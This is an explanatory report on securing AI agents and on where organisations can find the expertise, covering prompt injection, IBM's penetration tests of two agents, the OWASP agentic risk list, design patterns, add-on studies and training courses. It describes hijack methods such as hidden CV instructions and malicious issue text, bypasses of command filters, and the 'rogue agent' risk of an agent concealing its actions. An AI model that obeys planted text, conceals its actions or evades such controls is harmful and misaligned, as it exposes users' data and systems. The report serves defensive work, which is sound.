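# Securing AI agents: training engineers, building an internal security team, or using outside experts

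## What agentic applications are and where security expertise can come from

An agentic application, usually called an agent, is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions with little or no human approval of each step. The model acts through tools, which are functions it can call to do things such as read a file, send an e-mail or run code. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle expense claims. To do this work, an agent needs access to the repositories, mailboxes and payment systems that an employee would use, and an attacker who gains control of the agent gains that access too. Engineers who know how to prevent this are scarce, so an organisation has to decide whether to train its own engineers, hire specialists, pay outside experts, or build on components with protections switched on by default.

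### How an agent works

The word "agent" has no settled definition, but Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) makes a useful distinction between workflows, in which programmers fix the order of the steps in code and the model carries out individual steps, and agents, in which the model decides the order.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The program assembles a prompt, a single text containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user, and a single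 user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

The model produces text, and the program around it, which developers call the harness, turns that text into actions such as opening a file. The harness can also block an action or hold it until a human approves, so it is a natural place for security controls.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an agent that files receipts from a business trip. It transcribes each photo, categorises the expense and submits it. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask to fetch the company's expense policy and then continue under the rules it finds there. No programmer specified that step in advance, and the agent's next action now depends on a document on a shared drive.

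### Why this breaks an assumption of ordinary software security

Conventional software can keep instructions separate from data. When programmers fail to do this, attackers can get in. In SQL injection, the best-known case, a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, so a visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the command and the text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

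Language models have no equivalent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Suppose a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line in white type telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The model may well comply. This is prompt injection, in which text placed in a model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. In the indirect form, which matters most for agents, the attacker has no access to the system and leaves the text where the agent will read it.

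Developers try to restore the missing boundary. In Codex, each item in the prompt has a role that sets its priority, and some companies train their models to put the operator's instructions above anything that arrives from outside. These measures make attacks fail more often, but they depend on the model applying the ranking correctly every time. David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research literature, takes the same view but cites his post for it, so it is not independent support. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target agents through prompt injection.

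A second assumption, that the same input produces the same behavior, mostly holds for ordinary programs but fails for agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, warns that agents may act differently even on prompts that look identical. This happens partly because models generate text with some randomness and partly because the surrounding context changes. An agent that ignored a malicious e-mail in one test may obey it in the next, so testers have to repeat each test and measure how often the attack succeeds.

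Only some of the security risks of agents are new. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, separates risks that come from the model, such as indirect prompt injection, from those that agents share with all software, such as flawed password checks. For much the same reason, the six agencies advise organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks. Organisations therefore mostly need familiar security engineering expertise, plus an understanding of where the familiar fixes stop working. David C finds that many security professionals with web experience lack this understanding, mistaking prompt injection for a variant of SQL injection and expecting a similar fix.

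### The basic security concepts

Untrusted content is anything an agent reads that an outsider could have written, such as e-mails, web pages and issue reports. A tool's output can also be untrusted if the tool fetched it from somewhere public.

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. A calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings, when it needs only one person's, breaks this rule. The principle is old (Xu and colleagues trace it to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder), but prompt injection makes it more important, because an injected instruction can do no more than the agent's permissions allow. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a rule of thumb that practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": an agent becomes dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure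 to untrusted content and a way to send messages out. An e-mail agent that reads mail from strangers, sees the whole inbox and can write to anyone has all three. Restricting outgoing mail to approved recipients removes the third and makes theft much harder, but it also makes the agent somewhat less useful.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach. Developers need to know what a sandbox covers and what it doesn't. The Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own tool for running commands. Bolin notes that tools a user connects from elsewhere run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

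A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what they want and how they could reach it. For the CV-scoring system, it could be very short: an applicant who wants an interview could attack the system through their CV. If the system can also send e-mail or open other candidates' files, the threat model gets longer and the system needs more protection. David C suggests assuming that an attacker can directly use any tool the model can call, and asking what the worst result would be.

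A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a specific system and report how it was done. Red teaming is broader adversarial testing of an AI system, covering harmful behaviour as well as break-ins. Matt Honea, security chief of a health-care AI company, complains in SecurityWeek's *Red Teaming AI* that some people use "red teaming" for little more than trying out prompts, when it should include human weaknesses and even physical access. A customer who orders a "red team exercise" should therefore ask what the testers will attack. The number of successful attacks doesn't show how good the testing was. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported in November that a higher count may be one attack repeated, and that training agents on more injection attacks had left them easier to hijack.

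All of these concepts concern securing agents. Using agents for security work, whether to find flaws, watch networks or mount attacks, is a separate field with its own literature and specialists. The NIST notice and the Frontier Model Forum's brief both exclude attacks carried out with agents. The fields overlap in one case, when a company deploys an agent to defend its network. That agent reads untrusted content and holds powerful permissions, so someone has to secure it like any other agent.

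### Four sources of expertise

Organisations can train their existing engineers (upskilling). Whoever writes an agent also chooses its tools and permissions, so this training gives security knowledge to the people making those decisions. A cheaper variant is the security champion, a developer with extra security training who advises their own team. David C considers awareness among developers a key first step, and notes that many courses on building AI systems, though not all, now cover prompt injection.

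An internal security team gives a company specialists who stay and who can look across all of its agents, but they may not know the technology well. In a 2026 post for SANS, a security training company, instructor Ahmed AbuGharbia argues that businesses deploy agents without involving security teams that can't discuss how agents are built. The post advertises his own course, so he has an interest in making this argument, but his example is sound. If an agent has both a command line and an inbox, anyone who can email it has a possible route to the command line. A reviewer who doesn't know how the agent passes text between its tools will miss that route.

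Outside expertise is security knowledge bought or borrowed from another organisation. This includes help from consultants, penetration testers, vendors of security products, bug-bounty hunters, who earn a fee for each flaw they report, and sometimes academics. Even companies with large security teams use outsiders. Anthropic, for example, has external red-teamers attack its systems. Honea lists free and paid tools that test models or filter their inputs and outputs, but David C warns against any vendor that claims to "stop" prompt injection rather than reduce it.

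Finally, an organisation can draw on other people's expertise by adopting components that are secure by default. The Frontier Model Forum describes directories of vetted tools, and a "logged out" mode in which an agent works without the user's credentials. A more ambitious example is CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich. It converts the user's request into a small restricted program and tracks where every piece of data came from, so that text from a web page cannot become a command. Such protections can work even when the model does not spot the attack, but only if developers leave them switched on, and users can usually add tools from outside the vetted directory.

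Each source suits some tasks better than others:

| Source | Design | Building | Testing | Monitoring | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained engineers | Choose tools, permissions and approval steps | Write the controls | Run routine tests, but on their own work | Watch their own agent | Repair the code |
| Internal security team | Writes threat models, reviews designs | Sets rules and advises | Runs red teaming and penetration tests | Watches all agents | Leads the response |
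| Outside experts | Review designs | Seldom involved | Penetration tests, red teaming, bug bounties | Available as a service | Available on contract |
| Secure components | Narrow the choices | Supply sandboxes and vetted tools | Little | Supply logs and attack filters | Supply ways to revoke access or undo changes |

Most organisations combine training, an internal team and outside experts. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners more or less assumes this, since it recommends staff training, safe defaults, regular third-party reviews and rehearsed incident response together. How much of each an organisation needs depends on what it builds. A company that builds an agent on another firm's model usually has little control over how well that model resists prompt injection, but it controls the agent's permissions, sandbox and tools. An outside tester can report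 that an agent is open to attack, but only the organisation can decide that the remaining risk is acceptable, or that the task is a poor fit for a language model. The three sources also differ in cost and in the incentives they create.

### Where the choice comes from

Companies were choosing between training engineers, building internal security teams and hiring outside experts long before AI agents existed. In January 2002, after worms had spread through Microsoft's products, Bill Gates told the company's staff to put security ahead of new features. Microsoft trained its Windows developers and in 2004 made a secure development process mandatory. Banks and other software companies set up central software security groups that trained developers and reviewed their code. Over the same years, consultancies built businesses selling penetration tests, and from 2004 the payment card industry's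 security standard required one every year. Secure defaults took longer to arrive. SQL injection had been known since the 1990s, but according to David C, attacks peaked only around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made them rare on websites. AI companies later followed a similar sequence. Microsoft formed an AI red team in 2018, OpenAI brought in outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and that August thousands of visitors to the DEF CON hacker conference attacked models from several companies at a public event.

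In the 2000s, the people who needed security training were easy to identify because they wrote code. AbuGharbia points out that staff in marketing, finance and operations can now build working agents without any programming, and he expects most of those agents to go live without a security review. He gives no figures, but the mistakes he describes are basic. For example, an employee connects a personal assistant to the messaging service Telegram and leaves it answering anyone who writes to it. Pairing the agent with a single trusted account fixes most of the problem, but the employee has to know that the setting exists, and a course for the engineering department will not reach them.

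## What security tests and code studies of deployed agents show developers need to know

Testers who have broken into working agents and researchers who have read the code of many more keep finding the same mistakes, which suggest what developers need to know. The most detailed account is *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026), which describes two tests that an IBM Research team carried out on proprietary agents in 2025. Most earlier research had covered open-source agents, and companies with stricter coding standards and formal reviews might have done better.

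### The two IBM tests

The first target was an assistant that finds and fixes bugs in code on GitHub, a site where developers store projects (repositories) and discuss problems in threads called issues. When a repository's owner adds a special tag to an issue, the assistant receives the whole thread and a copy of the repository. One or more agents locate the faulty code and suggest fixes, and a judging step picks the best one. If the owner has turned on editing, more agents write the change, which a developer can review and accept.

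The testers considered two attackers. An outsider can read the code and open issues but can't change anything, so they write malicious instructions into an issue and wait for an honest owner to tag it. A malicious owner has registered their own repository and can also plant instructions or files in its code. Either attacker might want to insert a flaw into someone else's software, steal private code or take over the servers that run the assistant.

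Both attackers could succeed. When an issue contradicted the code, the assistant often treated the issue as correct, so a made-up error report could lead it to recommend a harmful change. It also posted detailed feedback when an attack failed. Because anyone could use the assistant, an attacker could practise on their own repository before attacking a valuable one.

The worst flaw was in a tool that let the assistant run commands on its server. The developers had listed the permitted commands, based on those the assistant often used in benchmark tests. Several of these commands have little-known features that start other programs, and the testers used them to run code of their choice. The code ran in a container, the usual way to isolate a program on a cloud server, but this container could connect to any outside address and read stored copies of other repositories. The testers had the source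 code and a diagram of the infrastructure, which saved them time, but they think a determined attacker could have worked out the same information from outside.

The second target was a platform where customers of an AI service build chatbots from ready-made tools and publish them. The testers assumed the attacker was an ordinary customer and tested whether that customer could break out of the chatbot's environment into the platform itself. They excluded attacks that only involved building a malicious chatbot, because anyone can do that on such a platform.

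The testers found two ways to run code through the agent's tools. One tool ran Python code that the model wrote. The model identified the testers' request as potentially unsafe but still wrote and ran the code. Another tool let customers supply their own code, and its debugging screen ran that code without involving the model, so any caution the model had learned could not prevent it. The environment where the code ran allowed unrestricted outgoing connections and contained security certificates and the addresses of internal services. Files also remained there between sessions, which could have exposed one customer's data to another.

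### What the developers relied on

After the tests, Eykholt and colleagues asked the developers what protections they had put in place. The GitHub assistant's team relied first on user approval, saying that an owner who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But the testers could write issues containing instructions that reached the assistant and did not appear on the web page, so an owner could approve instructions they could not see.

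Approval is a weak check even when users can see everything. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. The figure doesn't prove carelessness, because Anthropic was promoting an automated alternative and most of those prompts probably concerned routine commands. Still, people who approve nearly everything are likely to miss the rare request that matters.

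The team's second protection was a filter that compared each command with a list of permitted patterns and a list of forbidden ones. If a command matched a permitted pattern, the filter didn't check it against the forbidden ones. Fixing that mistake would have helped only a little, because a pattern filter checks how a command is written, and an attacker can usually find another way to write a command with the same effect.

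The developers also trusted the company's cloud infrastructure, which had hosted other applications without trouble and included monitoring for suspicious behaviour. The monitoring didn't flag the attack because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service instead of an outside address. Eykholt and colleagues compare an agent in this position to an insider an attacker can control.

The platform's developers had deliberately kept restrictions light because they saw the product as a place to experiment and assumed that customers would add safeguards before using a chatbot for real work.

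These teams all knew something about security. Approval steps, command lists and network monitoring all have a place in ordinary software, but the developers misjudged how much protection each would give once a model was choosing the actions and strangers were supplying some of the text.

### A common list of risks

OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its list of common web vulnerabilities, published a similar list for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the list's ten risks and gives an incident for most of them. The right-hand column below matches each risk with the skills that address it most directly.

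| OWASP entry | What goes wrong | What developers need to be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Planted text redirects the agent | Model threats from untrusted content |
| 2. Tool misuse | A legitimate tool does damage | Design narrow tools |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with leaked or excessive credentials | Restrict permissions |
| 4. Supply chain vulnerabilities | A third-party component is flawed or malicious | Vet and control add-ons |
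| 5. Unexpected code execution | Text ends up running as code | Isolate code and check tool inputs |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Planted text affects later sessions | Control what the agent stores |
| 7. Insecure communication between agents | Forged messages mislead other agents | Verify who sent each message |
| 8. Cascading failures | One error spreads through automated steps | Set limits and log actions |
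| 9. Exploitation of human trust | A persuasive explanation wins approval for a harmful act | Design approvals people can judge |
| 10. Rogue agents | The agent conceals its actions or acts on its own account | Log actions and keep a way to stop it |

IBM's tests produced examples of entries 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9. They did not cover forged messages between agents or agents that misbehave without an attacker, so the case for including those entries rests on other evidence. Hundreds of contributors helped write the list, drawing on incidents and expert judgement. An entry's position is a poor guide to how often the problem occurs.

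### Threat models, tools and permissions

A developer can start a threat model for an agent by listing everything the agent reads, who can write each item, and what the agent can do after reading it. For the GitHub assistant, the list would have shown both issue text that strangers can write and a tool that runs commands on a company server. The developers should have rejected the design because of that combination. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted content, that content must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The threat model should also cover what an attacker can learn, since detailed error messages helped IBM's testers refine their attempts.

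Narrow tools are easier to secure than general ones. The GitHub assistant had a general tool with a filter in front of it, so its developers had to anticipate every misuse. If an agent needs to search files, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest writing a function that only searches files, so there are no hidden features to exploit. Developers then have to write more tools, and the agent can do fewer things they didn't foresee.

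Permissions should also depend on the task. Eykholt and colleagues recommend deciding whether to allow each request based on who made it, which repository it concerns and how sensitive the data is. If the hijacked assistant's credential had been valid only for the repository under discussion, it could not have read the other repositories.

A refund limit can reduce the damage from an attack even if the model remains just as easy to fool. Suppose a shop's agent answers 200 customer emails a day and may refund up to $500 on each. An attacker who learns how to get the maximum every time can cost the shop 200 × $500 = $100,000 in a day. If the payment system refuses any refund that would take the day's total above $1,000, the shop can lose at most $1,000 a day from refunds, even if every injection succeeds.

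The cap works only if it is enforced in ordinary code outside the model, because an attacker can try to override a limit written into the prompt. It must count refunds from every copy of the agent together, and the system must check the total and record the payment in a single step. Otherwise two copies could both see that the shop had paid out $600 and both approve another $400, for a total of $1,400. On a day with many genuine complaints, some honest customers will have to wait for a human, and an attacker could use up the allowance out of spite. An attack that nobody notices still costs $30,000 over thirty days, so the system should alert someone when refunds reach the cap.

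A spending cap does not protect customers' data either. To protect it, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that the software around a customer-service agent should block access to all other customers' records while the agent is talking with one customer.

### Three design patterns

Limits reduce the damage a hijacked agent can do. Developers can also design the agent so that planted text is less likely to steer it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six such designs, and three of them show how widely the approaches differ.

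In the action-selector pattern, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A customer-service agent might fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct them to the page for changing a password. Attackers can't hijack the model through text in a database or on a web page, because the model never reads it. The customer's own message can still lead it to pick the wrong action, so every action on the list has to be safe. The pattern gives strong protection, but the agent can't handle requests that the developers did not foresee.

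Plan-then-execute is less restrictive. The agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss, it plans to read the calendar and then write one e-mail to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third step, but it can change what the e-mail says, because the calendar supplies the content.

The dual-model pattern uses a privileged model to plan and call tools, and a quarantined model, which has no tools, to process untrusted text. The privileged model never receives that text. Ordinary software passes the results between them as labelled placeholders, so the privileged model can issue an instruction such as "send this to the address we found" without receiving the address itself. CaMeL is a more elaborate version of this pattern.

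In the shop, the quarantined model could read each e-mail and return only an order number and a reason from a fixed list. Ordinary code would check that the order belonged to the sender before anything else happened. An attacker could still falsely claim that a lamp was broken, as any customer could.

These patterns limit an agent most when it needs to read freely. For coding agents, the safest design Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider turns outside code and documentation into a strictly formatted description, with no prose or examples. That would make an assistant for bug reports much less useful, since a bug report is mostly prose. The researchers think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current language models, and they advise building agents for specific tasks. Developers therefore have to judge how much freedom a task requires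 before they pick a pattern, and may find that it requires more than they can safely allow.

### Isolation, checks and logs

Isolation can limit the damage after an attack succeeds. Eykholt and colleagues advise treating all code that an agent runs as untrusted. They recommend running it under an account with few rights, in a container that holds no passwords or certificates, and letting it connect only to named addresses. Restricting connections would have made a large difference in both tests, because an intruder who gets code running in a container usually needs an outgoing connection to control it and to carry data away. Without one, the intruder may still do damage inside the container but will find it much harder to go further.

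A sandbox can't prevent harm from output the agent is allowed to produce. The GitHub assistant was supposed to propose code changes, so even a perfect sandbox would let a harmful proposal through. Developers need separate checks on what goes into each tool and what comes out. The most dependable checks are simple rules written in ordinary code. For example, a refund must be a positive number below the limit, and a recipient must appear on an approved list. Output checks can look for passwords or internal addresses before a reply leaves the system.

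Developers should not rely on the model to check inputs. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, planted malicious values in text that agents would pass to other programs. In a small pilot, GPT-4o mini tidied up values such as city names, which happened to stop the attack, but passed web addresses and dates along unchanged. GPT-4o, a stronger model, rejected values that looked like code but missed those that looked ordinary. Both models are old, and current ones may catch more. The researchers recommend checking every value at the point where the receiving program accepts it.

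Ordinary logs may show that a program opened a file, but not that the agent did so because of a sentence in an e-mail. IBM's testers found that developers didn't always record the agent's reasoning, its actions and the results it received. A useful log for the refund agent would link each payment to the e-mail that prompted it, the tool call and the rule that allowed it. This log will also contain customers' data and hostile text, so developers have to restrict who can read it and be careful about giving it to another model.

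### Third-party add-ons

Developers rarely write everything an agent uses. They install skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts, and connect the agent to tool servers, which are programs that offer it extra tools. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,660 public coding-agent setups and found that 15.4% either did not fix a tool server's version or approved broad categories of command in advance. Without a fixed version, the next installation may fetch different code, including a release that an attacker has tampered with. About a quarter of the setups that used tool servers had this problem. The researchers counted settings in files and did not observe whether anyone came to harm.

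*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) found that the odds of a vulnerability were 2.12 times as high in add-on skills with scripts as in those containing only instructions. To find out which flaws an attacker could reach, Li and colleagues scanned all 48,682 skills in ClawHub, the largest public registry, and checked the main warnings by hand.

Among the add-on skills whose outside software the researchers could identify, about half relied on a version with a publicly known vulnerability, but the agent's input could reach the vulnerable code in only 3.0% of those cases. Flaws in the skills' own scripts were rarer and much more dangerous. The researchers confirmed such flaws in 315 add-on skills, and they were able to exploit 21 of the 22 flaws of this general kind that they tried in a sandbox. A developer who works through a standard scanner's list of outdated packages could therefore spend weeks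 on the less urgent problem. Developers need to learn how to trace whether an attacker's text can get from the agent's input to the flaw.

### How common the gaps are

IBM's account covers two products in depth. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) studied 157 open-source agents in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*. They chose projects with at least 100 GitHub stars, a measure of user interest, in which a model could act through, for example, a browser or a command line. Reviewers read the code, settings, documentation and tests. They recorded where each agent could act, which controls its developers had built and what those developers had tested, and how untrusted content or a model's decision might lead to a sensitive action.

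Most projects had some controls. Of the 148 whose agents could run commands, 137 had an approval or authorisation step, but only 103 had a sandbox or other isolation. Of the 155 that handled credentials in their settings, 99 had visible measures to manage or hide secrets. Even within one project, developers might protect a command when a user types it but leave the same action open through a plugin or an automatic mode.

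Testing was weaker. Conventional software tests appeared in 137 projects and security or safety tests in 95, but only 8 (5.1%) tested for prompt injection or similar attacks. For example, the developers of browser-use, a browser agent, test that forbidden websites stay blocked and that the agent's view of a page leaves out password fields. The reviewers found no test of whether hostile text on a permitted page could take over the agent.

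Dai and colleagues recommend writing tests that fail when someone removes a protection. For the shop's agent, a developer could feed it an e-mail that demands repeated refunds, assume the model obeys, and confirm that payments stop at $1,000. The result then doesn't depend on whether the model falls for that message on a given day. If a colleague later deletes the cap, the test fails before the change affects customers.

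The figures describe only what reviewers could see in a repository. A sandbox in the code may not work, and a company may have unpublished protections on its servers. The reviewers settled disagreements by discussion and did not measure how often they agreed beforehand. The sample leans towards coding and browser agents, so the figures apply better to those than to business software. The shortage of injection tests is the most reliable finding, because even if the reviewers had missed half of the tests, only about one in ten agents would have them.

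### Ready-made protection or trained developers

Eykholt and colleagues conclude that agents have become too complex for typical developers to secure. They argue that researchers should supply "plug-and-play" tools, such as a hardened sandbox that a developer can add with a simple call, instead of telling developers to build securely. If they are right, the few people who build such tools need most of the expertise described above, and other developers mainly need to choose good tools.

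Li and colleagues have the best experimental evidence for this view. They ran 200 suspect add-on skills with a live agent and planted malicious text in the content the agent read. The attack worked in 97 cases. In 95 of those, the agent sent its whole command to a shell, a program that interprets typed commands, and the shell treated part of the attacker's text as an instruction before the add-on skill started running.

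The researchers then repeated the 97 cases with the agent's original tool and with a version that passed the program's name and its inputs separately, much as parameterised queries curbed SQL injection. Attacks worked again in 92 cases with the original tool but in only 10 with the changed one. This reduction didn't require training any authors or editing any add-on skills. Most of this testing used GPT-4o mini, so the rates will differ for current models, but the way a shell interprets text doesn't depend on the model.

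Waiting for add-on skill authors to fix vulnerable software looks much less promising. Six months after their first scan, Li and colleagues found that skill authors had upgraded or removed the vulnerable software behind only 1.7% of the warnings the researchers could recheck, although 55% of the affected skills had a new version.

Protection that developers must switch on is less effective than protection that is on by default. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) draws on data from more than 1,200 organisations that use the company's cloud security product. Of those using Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications, 57.1% had not set up its optional guardrails, which filter a model's inputs and outputs. Orca profits from concern about such gaps, its customers are not a random sample, and some may use other filters. Even so, the figure suggests that many organisations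 do not turn on optional protection. Defaults also differ among coding agents. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven systems' source code, reports that Codex and Google's Gemini CLI come with their own sandboxes, while Claude Code offers one as an option.

The IBM paper also contains some of the best evidence against its conclusion. The second system the testers broke into was a ready-made product for people who wanted to build agents without becoming experts. Its makers left security to their customers, who could reasonably have assumed the makers had dealt with it. A component saves its users work only if someone competent has built and tested it, and buyers need to know enough to ask what it covers.

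Eykholt and colleagues also examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. Its developers had added many protections, including detailed lists of who may contact the agent and which tools it may use. But users can set rules for the whole system, an agent, a session or a tool, and which rule applies depends on a complicated order of precedence. The researchers warn that users can easily misconfigure the rules or weaken them to get work done. An automatic audit may miss the mistake because the policy is valid, even though it isn't what the user meant. The main session also runs outside the sandbox by default.

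Specialists also make mistakes with such rules. Kapner and colleagues at Red Hat built a scanner to find risky permissions and a second program to check its results. Both programs applied the same Claude Code rule incorrectly and raised 62 false alarms, which the researchers found only when they went back to the documentation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

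Eykholt and colleagues at IBM recommend fine-grained access control for every agent, but their own review of OpenClaw shows how hard such control is to configure. Who should set up a protection probably depends on its type. Isolation, blocked outgoing connections and safe handling of commands are much the same for every agent, so a few specialists can build them once and switch them on for everyone. Permissions depend on the agent's work. A supplier can provide a daily spending cap, but only the shop can decide to set it at $1,000 and send refunds above that amount to a human.

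Good components therefore reduce what developers need to learn but do not eliminate it. Most developers do not need to know how to build a sandbox, but they still need to recognise untrusted content, set sensible limits on each tool, know what the ready-made protection leaves out, and test the result. The ten attacks that still worked after Li and colleagues' change support this, since each exploited a flaw in the add-on skill's own code, which a safer way of running commands could not fix.

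### From flaws to causes

The two IBM penetration tests show that proprietary agents can have basic flaws despite formal reviews, but they cannot be used to estimate how many do. IBM's team tests systems regularly and chose to publish these two, and testers have more reason to write up a successful break-in than a test that found little. The later study of OpenClaw cannot show whether agents have improved since 2025, because OpenClaw is a different product, built in the open by different people.

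It is also hard to tell what caused a flaw. The GitHub assistant's developers seemed to misunderstand what approval and monitoring could do, and training might have corrected that. The platform's developers deliberately kept restrictions light, which could reflect a product decision as much as a gap in knowledge. Authors who released new versions of add-on skills without updating vulnerable software may not have known about the problem, or may have lacked the time or a reason to fix it. A course would help those who did not know, but would do little for the others. Eykholt and colleagues do not report what security training any of the developers had, and neither IBM's tests nor the code studies compare trained and untrained developers doing the same work.

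## How training programmes for agent security are structured

A course that covers command filters could help a developer who trusts a weak one because nobody explained its limits. Syllabi show what providers plan to teach, to whom and in what order. They don't show what people learn, and most are also advertisements, but they still help an organisation find out which skills it can buy courses for and which it will have to teach itself.

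### The main kinds of programme

The consultancy INNOQ's *Agentic Software Security Training* is a two-day course for software architects and developers. It starts with attacks such as prompt injection and tampered tools, then moves on to threat modelling, sandboxes and permissions. It also covers how a company should approve, run and retire connections that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tool servers. INNOQ calls the course hands-on but publishes no timetable, so a buyer would need to ask how many hours learners spend repairing code. NobleProg, a training company, offers a similar course for software engineers that centres on repairing an application. Learners restrict what the application can retrieve and do, add approval steps and spending limits, write automated attack tests, and leave with the hardened application.

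OWASP's tiered *AST10 Training & Certification Program* covers only add-on skills. It begins with three free lessons on the main risks, which take about two and a half hours in total. Paid courses then divide learners by job. People who write add-on skills repair one that contains three security flaws, build another from a specification and write security tests. People who run platforms set up automatic scanning, and architects produce threat models and rules for a whole registry. The hours for the individual courses add up to about 24 if a learner studies one platform, but the headings for the three levels suggest 14 to 19. Given this mismatch and the placeholder text still on the programme's website, the syllabus is best read as a plan that OWASP may not yet have taught in full.

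A game can introduce the subject in about two hours, with no coding. GitHub's *Hack the AI agent* presents the fourth season of the company's free Secure Code Game, in which players type ordinary requests to a deliberately vulnerable assistant called ProdBot and try to make it reveal a password file. At first ProdBot only runs commands in a sandbox. Over the next four levels it gains web access, tool servers, add-on skills with a lasting memory, and finally a team of six agents. Real products tend to grow in the same way, and players learn that each new feature gives an attacker another way in. Because the goal of every level is to read the file, players get much more practice in attacking agents than in fixing them.

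University courses have time to let students build an agent before they attack it. *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (Feng and Baker-Robinson, 2025) describes a course that Portland State University ran in spring and autumn 2024. Students compare models, build applications, attack them, and then use models for security tasks such as analysing malicious code. Only the third part is mainly about securing applications. It starts with a simple prompt injection on a review site, continues with agents that have too much power or don't check their inputs, and ends with an attack hidden in a document that the agent retrieves. Building first should help students see how text travels between an agent's tools. The slides, exercises, code and recordings are free for anyone to adapt.

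The longest course devoted to agents is SANS Institute's *SEC546*, which takes five days in a classroom or 30 hours online. The first day covers prompt injection, design patterns and permissions. Later days cover memory, tool servers, sandboxes, agents that control a browser, and messages between agents. The last day ends with an exercise in defending a system against a multi-stage attack. The 19 labs take up much of the course, and SANS advises online learners to set aside 15 to 25 hours for them. SANS aims the course at security staff more than at product developers. Learners need to be able to read and change Python code.

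SANS Institute's *SEC545* is the same length and has 20 labs, but it covers model training, data pipelines and the use of AI to investigate incidents as well as agents and MCP. It also prepares learners for the GIAC AI Platform Security certificate. SANS prices vary by course and event, but in 2026 a six-day class on network monitoring cost $8,780, plus $999 for its certificate.

Other certificates depend mainly on an exam. CompTIA's *SecAI+*, launched in February 2026, is for people with at least two years of practical security experience. Securing AI systems makes up 40% of the exam, and the rest covers basic concepts, using AI for security, and governance. CompTIA's summary of the objectives mentions attacks on models and data pipelines but not agents or their tools. The exam costs $359, according to ACI Learning's *CompTIA SecAI+*.

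ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, offers its AI security management certificate (AAISM) only to people who already hold CISM or CISSP, two established management certificates. Trainocate's *Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM)* describes a two-and-a-half-hour exam with 90 multiple-choice questions, which costs $459 or $599 depending on membership. Trainocate also sells a two-day preparation course. A manager who passes should know how to assign responsibility for an agent's risks, but the exam does not require candidates to secure an agent themselves.

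| Programme | Audience | Length | Practical work | Assessment | Price | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INNOQ | Architects and developers | 2 days | Hands-on, share unpublished | None listed | On request | No published schedule |
| OWASP | Authors, reviewers and hosts of add-on skills | About 24 hours plus projects | Exercises at every level | Quizzes, projects and exams | Basics free, then $99 to $199 a course | Updated March 2026 |
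| Feng and Baker-Robinson | Computer science students | One term | Labs throughout | Not published | Materials free | Ran twice in 2024 |
| GitHub | Anyone | About 2 hours | All of it | Five levels | Free | Four seasons since March 2023 |
| SANS Institute, SEC546 | Security staff who know Python | 5 days | 19 labs | Final defence exercise | Varies by event | New course |
| SANS Institute, SEC545 | Security staff who know cloud tools | 5 days | 20 labs | Final contest, separate certificate exam | Varies by event | Expanded from 3 days to 5 |
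| CompTIA | Security staff with experience | 30 to 60 hours of study | Labs in the study material | One-hour exam with some practical tasks | $359 for the exam | Exam retires after about 3 years |
| ISACA | Certified security managers | 2-day preparation course | None listed | Multiple-choice exam | $459 or $599 for the exam | Holders renew every 3 years |

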